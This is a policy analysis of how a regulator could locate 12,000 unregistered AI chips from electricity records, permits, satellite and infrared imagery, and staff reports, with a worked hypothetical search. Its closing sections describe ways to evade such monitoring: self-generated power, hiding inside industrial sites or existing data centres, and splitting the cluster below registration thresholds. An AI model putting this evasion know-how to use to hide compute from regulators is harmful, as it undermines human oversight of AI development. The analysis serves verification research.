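If the 12,000 chips missing from the invented country's register all ran at one site, they would use about as much electricity as 14,000 households, based on a comparison for a larger cluster in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). They would also need a building that could remove the heat. The building's electricity supplier, the council that approved the work and the electricians who did it would all know something about the site, even if none of them had seen an AI chip.

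A regulator could collect these traces, but each of them also fits sites that have nothing to do with AI.

| Trace | Who has it | What it shows | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Network company | Applicant, address, megawatts wanted | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, projects that never go ahead |
| Metered load | Electricity supplier | Power used, by month or by half hour | Mines, ordinary data centres, cold stores |
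| Building and water permits | Local government | Owner, floor plan, cooling water | Warehouses, factories |
| Air-quality permit | Environmental regulator | Number and size of generators | Hospitals, ordinary data centres |
| Satellite image | Imagery companies | Cooling units, generators, substation | Warehouses, other industrial sites |
| Infrared image | Imagery companies, drone operators | Heat from roofs and cooling units | Bakeries, foundries, greenhouses |
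| Report by staff or contractors | The people themselves | Possibly the chips and the tenant | Rumours, grudges, honest mistakes |

Using these traces to find unregistered AI clusters is still a proposal. The closest real examples are researchers' maps of AI data centres and a US agency's attempt to count cryptocurrency mines.

### Electricity

An operator that needs 17 MW usually has to ask the local network company for a connection long before it starts operating. Some information about these requests is public. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, reported new loads in 2024, many of them large data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute finds and measures AI sites.

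Requests for electricity capacity are a poor guide to what companies will build. In Texas, cryptocurrency miners had requested 41 GW, but only 9 GW had an approved planning study, according to EUCI's *Facing a growing crypto-mining sector, the U.S. to require reports of power use by miners*.

Meter readings show how much electricity a site actually uses. A cluster running constantly at 17 MW uses about 149 GWh a year, and its load probably falls much less at night than an office block's. But mines, ordinary data centres and cold stores also run around the clock. From monthly bills, the regulator could list the large users but could not tell which were clusters.

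More frequent power readings might help a regulator recognise a cluster that trains models. Chips in a training run work in step, so one fault can stop them all. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that when Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Each interruption would probably cause a short drop in power. Cryptocurrency mining machines work independently, so a mine should not show the same pattern. But a half-hourly meter could easily miss these drops, and an operator could hide them by running pointless calculations on the idle chips. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to work out what chips are doing from their power use if a government is trying to disguise it.

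The regulator also needs a legal right to see electricity readings. Data on large crypto mines is often in private contracts with utilities, according to Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington*. If the regulator had a power like New Zealand's to demand information from any person, it could ask each supplier for all its customers above a certain size without first naming a suspect.

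Some illegal cryptocurrency miners bypass the meter, so their use never appears on a bill. The network company can look for this by comparing the power entering a district with the power it bills. If a substation delivers 40 MW, customers' meters add up to 30 MW and normal losses are 2 MW, somebody is using 8 MW without paying. A company with 12,000 chips, worth about $360 million at $30,000 each, would probably pay its bill, if only to avoid the network company's attention.

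### Permits

Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit, because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. The permit can give the number and capacity of the generators. For a 17 MW site, it might list eight 2.5 MW generators, which is enough to run everything with one out of service and far more than a small hospital would need. Adding up the generators' capacity can underestimate a site's peak load, because the largest AI data centres increasingly have less backup capacity than their peak load, according to Epoch AI.

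Permit applications can also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Many local governments put the applications online, but practice varies, especially between countries. A regulator would do better to search for large generators and cooling systems than for the words "data centre", which would miss an application that described the work as refitting a warehouse.

According to Truthout, smaller cryptocurrency mines are often exempt from local permits and frequently move to find cheaper electricity. A small AI cluster in an existing building might also leave little paperwork.

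A permit also records only what a company is allowed to do. xAI, the company behind the Colossus cluster in Memphis, had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the site by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The company began removing turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. Everybody already knew where the site was, so detecting the extra turbines was easier than finding an unknown site would be.

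### Satellite and infrared images

An AI data centre can look like a warehouse from above. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A large building with only lorries and loading bays visible around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The cooling units also give a rough idea of the site's power, because almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its size and the number of fans, and then calculates:

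IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak ratio of total power to IT power

Suppose an image shows 18 chillers that can each remove 0.8 MW of heat, or 14.4 MW in total. Dividing by an overhead of 1.2, which allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, gives about 12 MW for the computers. If the whole site needs 1.4 times as much power as the computers, it uses about 16.8 MW.

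At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where Epoch AI had another estimate of a site's IT power, the method's result was 77 to 118 per cent of that estimate. Epoch AI had adjusted the method using the same reference data, so these comparisons probably overstate its accuracy. Further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that the method's estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For the site with 18 chillers, that would mean a total of 12 to 24 MW.

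Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, and so first calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method also fails for standard Amazon buildings, which can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside.

Searching a whole country with satellite images would be slow and expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so covering 10,000 square kilometres once would cost at least $150,000. Images of ten suspicious addresses might cost a few thousand dollars. The Federation considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres and better for following construction at a known site.

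A lead can narrow the search, as it did when Epoch AI found an Amazon site in Mississippi. Its researchers had read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, so they looked there for freshly cleared land. They then compared the new buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite were often enough to find cleared land, which is visible even at low resolution.

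Infrared images could help a regulator assess a building that has no visible cooling equipment. An apparently empty warehouse that gives off 17 MW of heat would warrant investigation, although the source could be a furnace. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a data centre has started operating. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details down to 3.5 metres. The Federation expects useful signs of data centres to be visible at that resolution but leaves testing this to future research.

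### Reports by staff and contractors

People who have been inside the building can report what satellite images cannot show. A technician may know the type of chip, and an electrician may know that a supposed cold store has no refrigerators. Either may be wrong about whether the site has to register, so their reports should start an inquiry rather than settle it.

Baker and colleagues propose finding hidden data centres through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, with satellite images only as a supplement. Interviews need little new technology, but they work only if accomplices cannot lie convincingly. A domestic regulator could begin by interviewing people who have less to lose by talking, such as the contractor who installed the electrical transformers.

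Suppose each person who knows about a hidden cluster has a 2 per cent chance of contacting the regulator in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is about 64 per cent if 50 people know about the cluster, and 18 per cent if only ten do. These figures are invented, and people's decisions to report may not be independent, because staff who fear for their jobs may all stay silent.

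### How much of the world researchers have mapped

Pilz and colleagues built a list of AI clusters from public information. They ran automated web searches for terms such as "GPU cluster", covering 12 days of news at a time from 2019 to early 2025. They then used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results. More than 20,000 websites yielded about 2,500 possible clusters, which the researchers checked by hand. They also used other sources, including the Top500 list of supercomputers. The dataset had 825 entries, but they analysed only 470 because many of the rest were possible duplicates, too small or not yet operating.

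They estimated that they had found 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI cluster capacity. They found 43 per cent of Meta's reported H100 chips, but only 5 per cent of Google's and none of Apple's. Companies often have no reason to announce a cluster, especially a smaller one, and some want to keep theirs secret from competitors. A search that relies on announcements will therefore tend to miss the sites a regulator most needs to find.

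Epoch AI now covers much more than the earlier list. It estimated that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 per cent. The improvement is hard to measure because the two projects define a site differently. Pilz and colleagues treated the chips on one continuous campus as one site, while Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them.

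Both projects estimated their coverage by comparing the chips they had found with estimates of chips made, sold or owned. The difference, like the 12,000 chips in the invented country, shows how many chips are missing but not where they are.

Epoch AI can also measure large sites in countries where it would have trouble getting official records. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and information about the available chips to estimate that the computers at a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia account for 170 MW, ten times the 17 MW in the invented country. Epoch AI acknowledges that its database could be missing many data centres below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of computing. Even when it has measured a site well, it often does not know which AI company uses the chips.

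A regulator could use such databases to check its register for obvious gaps, but they are unlikely to list a 17 MW site whose owner has not publicized it.

### The American search for cryptocurrency mines

The nearest government precedent is the work of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects the country's energy statistics, to identify cryptocurrency mines. By early 2024 it had identified 137 mines in 21 states, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), but it had precise locations for only 52 of them, according to EUCI.

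The mines that the EIA identified typically had 10,000 to 30,000 machines. If each machine used about 3 kW, a typical mine would draw 30 to 90 MW, about two to five times as much as the missing AI chips. The agency still didn't know exactly where most of these mines were.

The EIA estimated the electricity used by US cryptocurrency mining both from a Cambridge index, which estimates the consumption of the whole Bitcoin network, and from data it collected on the mines it had identified. It also tracked generation at five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where mining had taken place, a useful method for sites that get their power directly from a plant. Even so, the EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) gives a wide range for mining's share of US electricity, from 0.6 to 2.3 per cent.

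The agency then launched a mandatory emergency survey of miners under a federal law that lets it demand information from any company engaged in "major energy consumption". Riot Platforms, a mining company, and a Texas industry association sued in February 2024, arguing that the EIA had no good reason to use an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public consultation. Within weeks the agency abandoned the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

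The dispute was about procedure, so it does not show that a survey of large electricity users is unlawful. An AI regulator could avoid the same problem by setting up its survey through the ordinary procedure before it urgently needs the answers. The EIA said it would keep refining its list of mines, according to the American Public Power Association. A later Congressional Research Service report, *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector*, still lists better counting and tracking of mines as an option for the federal government.

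The EIA wanted national statistics, so it could tolerate a missing address. A regulator enforcing a register of AI clusters could not, but it would have chip sales records to narrow its search.

### A search for the missing 17 MW

Suppose the regulator in the invented country has not yet traced any sales. It knows only that 12,000 chips are missing and that together they would need about 17 MW, and it looks for a single site holding all of them.

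The regulator asks electricity suppliers for every customer that averaged more than 5 MW in any month of the past two years, rather than searching for exactly 17 MW, because the actual load could be quite different. Errors in its count of deliveries could put the load anywhere from 12.6 to 21 MW. The power per chip is also uncertain. Pilz and colleagues' method would give a peak of nearly 19 MW if the chips were H100s, and average use is usually well below the peak. The operator may also have installed only some of the chips so far.

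| Step | Sites left |
|---|---|
| List customers above 5 MW | 420 |
| Remove registered clusters and users with a known, matching load | 38 |
| Remove sites whose permits explain the load | 11 |
| Remove sites whose images fit the stated use | 5 |
| Remove sites that answer a written demand convincingly | 1 |

1. **List the large loads.** The suppliers return 420 names and addresses, with two years of monthly readings. The regulator combines meters at the same address, because an operator could have several accounts.

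2. **Remove known users.** Most of the 420 are factories, mines, waterworks and railways whose load has hardly changed for years. The regulator removes these and the registered clusters, but only if their registered chips account for the power they use. It keeps ordinary data centres on the list, because one of their tenants could own the missing chips. This leaves 38 sites.

3. **Match the permits.** At 27 sites, permits describe something that would use the extra power, such as an electric furnace or a large cold store. The other 11 include a former cardboard factory that used to draw 3 MW and now draws 15. Its new owner has a permit for eight 2.5 MW generators, but the building permit mentions only "storage".

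4. **Check the images.** Six of the 11 have furnaces or other equipment that fits what their owners say they do. Three have rows of cooling units, including the cardboard factory, which has 18 chillers where lorries used to park. At the last two, the roof hides any equipment. The regulator keeps these as well, because some data centres have no visible cooling.

5. **Send a written demand.** The regulator asks each of the five owners what equipment uses the power, who owns it and who supplied it. Two turn out to be cryptocurrency mines and send invoices for their machines. Two are ordinary data centres and name their tenants, whose purchase records show no large orders of AI chips. The owner of the cardboard factory replies that its contract with a tenant forbids it to answer.

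6. **Inspect.** The load, the generators and the refusal together give the regulator a much better case for a warrant than the electricity bill alone. Inside, inspectors count 11,200 AI chips and compare their serial numbers with the makers' sales records. They also check the network, since the law applies to chips that work together.

Scher and Thiergart propose similar visits for international agreements. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such inspections immediately, without new technology, as long as the other country let the inspectors in. In the invented country, a court can order the owner to let inspectors in.

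The second step, which removes 382 sites using office records, is the most likely to go wrong. A dishonest operator could buy a closed factory and keep the factory's name on the electricity account. The regulator could pick 20 of the 382 sites at random and visit them, or at least look at recent images. If it found an unexplained computer hall at even one, it would need to recheck the rest.

### Where the search fails

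The cardboard factory was easy to find because one site drew all the power from the grid. Other arrangements would leave fewer traces.

| Arrangement of the 12,000 chips | What the electricity supplier sees | Best remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| One site with its own gas turbines | Little or nothing | Gas deliveries, air permit, aerial images |
| A hall inside a 60 MW steelworks | Growth from 60 to 77 MW | Staff, contractors, new cooling units |
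| A data centre that replaces older servers | Perhaps no change | List of tenants, chip sales |
| 24 sites with 500 chips each | 0.7 MW at each site | Chip sales, payments, network contracts |

A site with its own power plant may not appear on the list of large electricity customers, but it still needs fuel. Gas turbines that turn a third of the fuel's energy into electricity would burn roughly 40 million cubic metres a year to supply 17 MW, so the regulator could also ask gas suppliers for their large customers. Turbines are also hard to hide from aerial imagery, which showed them at xAI's site in Memphis.

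A cluster is probably harder to find at a mixed-use site. A steelworks has a good reason to use a lot of power, and heat from its furnaces would hide the cluster's heat in an infrared image. The regulator might notice the extra 17 MW, but not if the steelworks had closed a furnace in the same month. A cluster would be even harder to find in an existing data centre, which already has cooling, generators and a large connection. Only somebody who had seen the tenants' contracts or been inside would know that AI chips had replaced a bank's servers.

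Teague and colleagues conclude that a large underwater data centre could escape detection once it was running, but that satellite images of shipyards and cable-laying ships would probably reveal its construction or maintenance. They think it would be easier to evade a treaty by hiding a data centre in an ordinary-looking industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention. Underground sites such as old mines are another option, and are easier to maintain than sites on the seabed.

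Splitting the cluster across 24 sites defeats most of these methods. Each site would use about 0.7 MW, as much as many ordinary businesses. Lowering the cut-off from 5 MW to 0.5 MW would include them but could lengthen the regulator's list from 420 customers to several thousand. Small computer halls may also need no special permits or visible equipment. Satellite images alone would probably not be enough to find even the unsplit 17 MW cluster, because the Federation of American Scientists limits its method mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

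Hiding a cluster this way would slow training and require more staff and 24 leases. It might also be legal. If the register covers sites with at least 5,000 chips, none of the 24 has to register, however closely they work together. Even if the rule counted all of a company's chips together, the regulator would have to find the sites through sales records, because 24 modest electricity bills in different towns would give it no reason to connect them.
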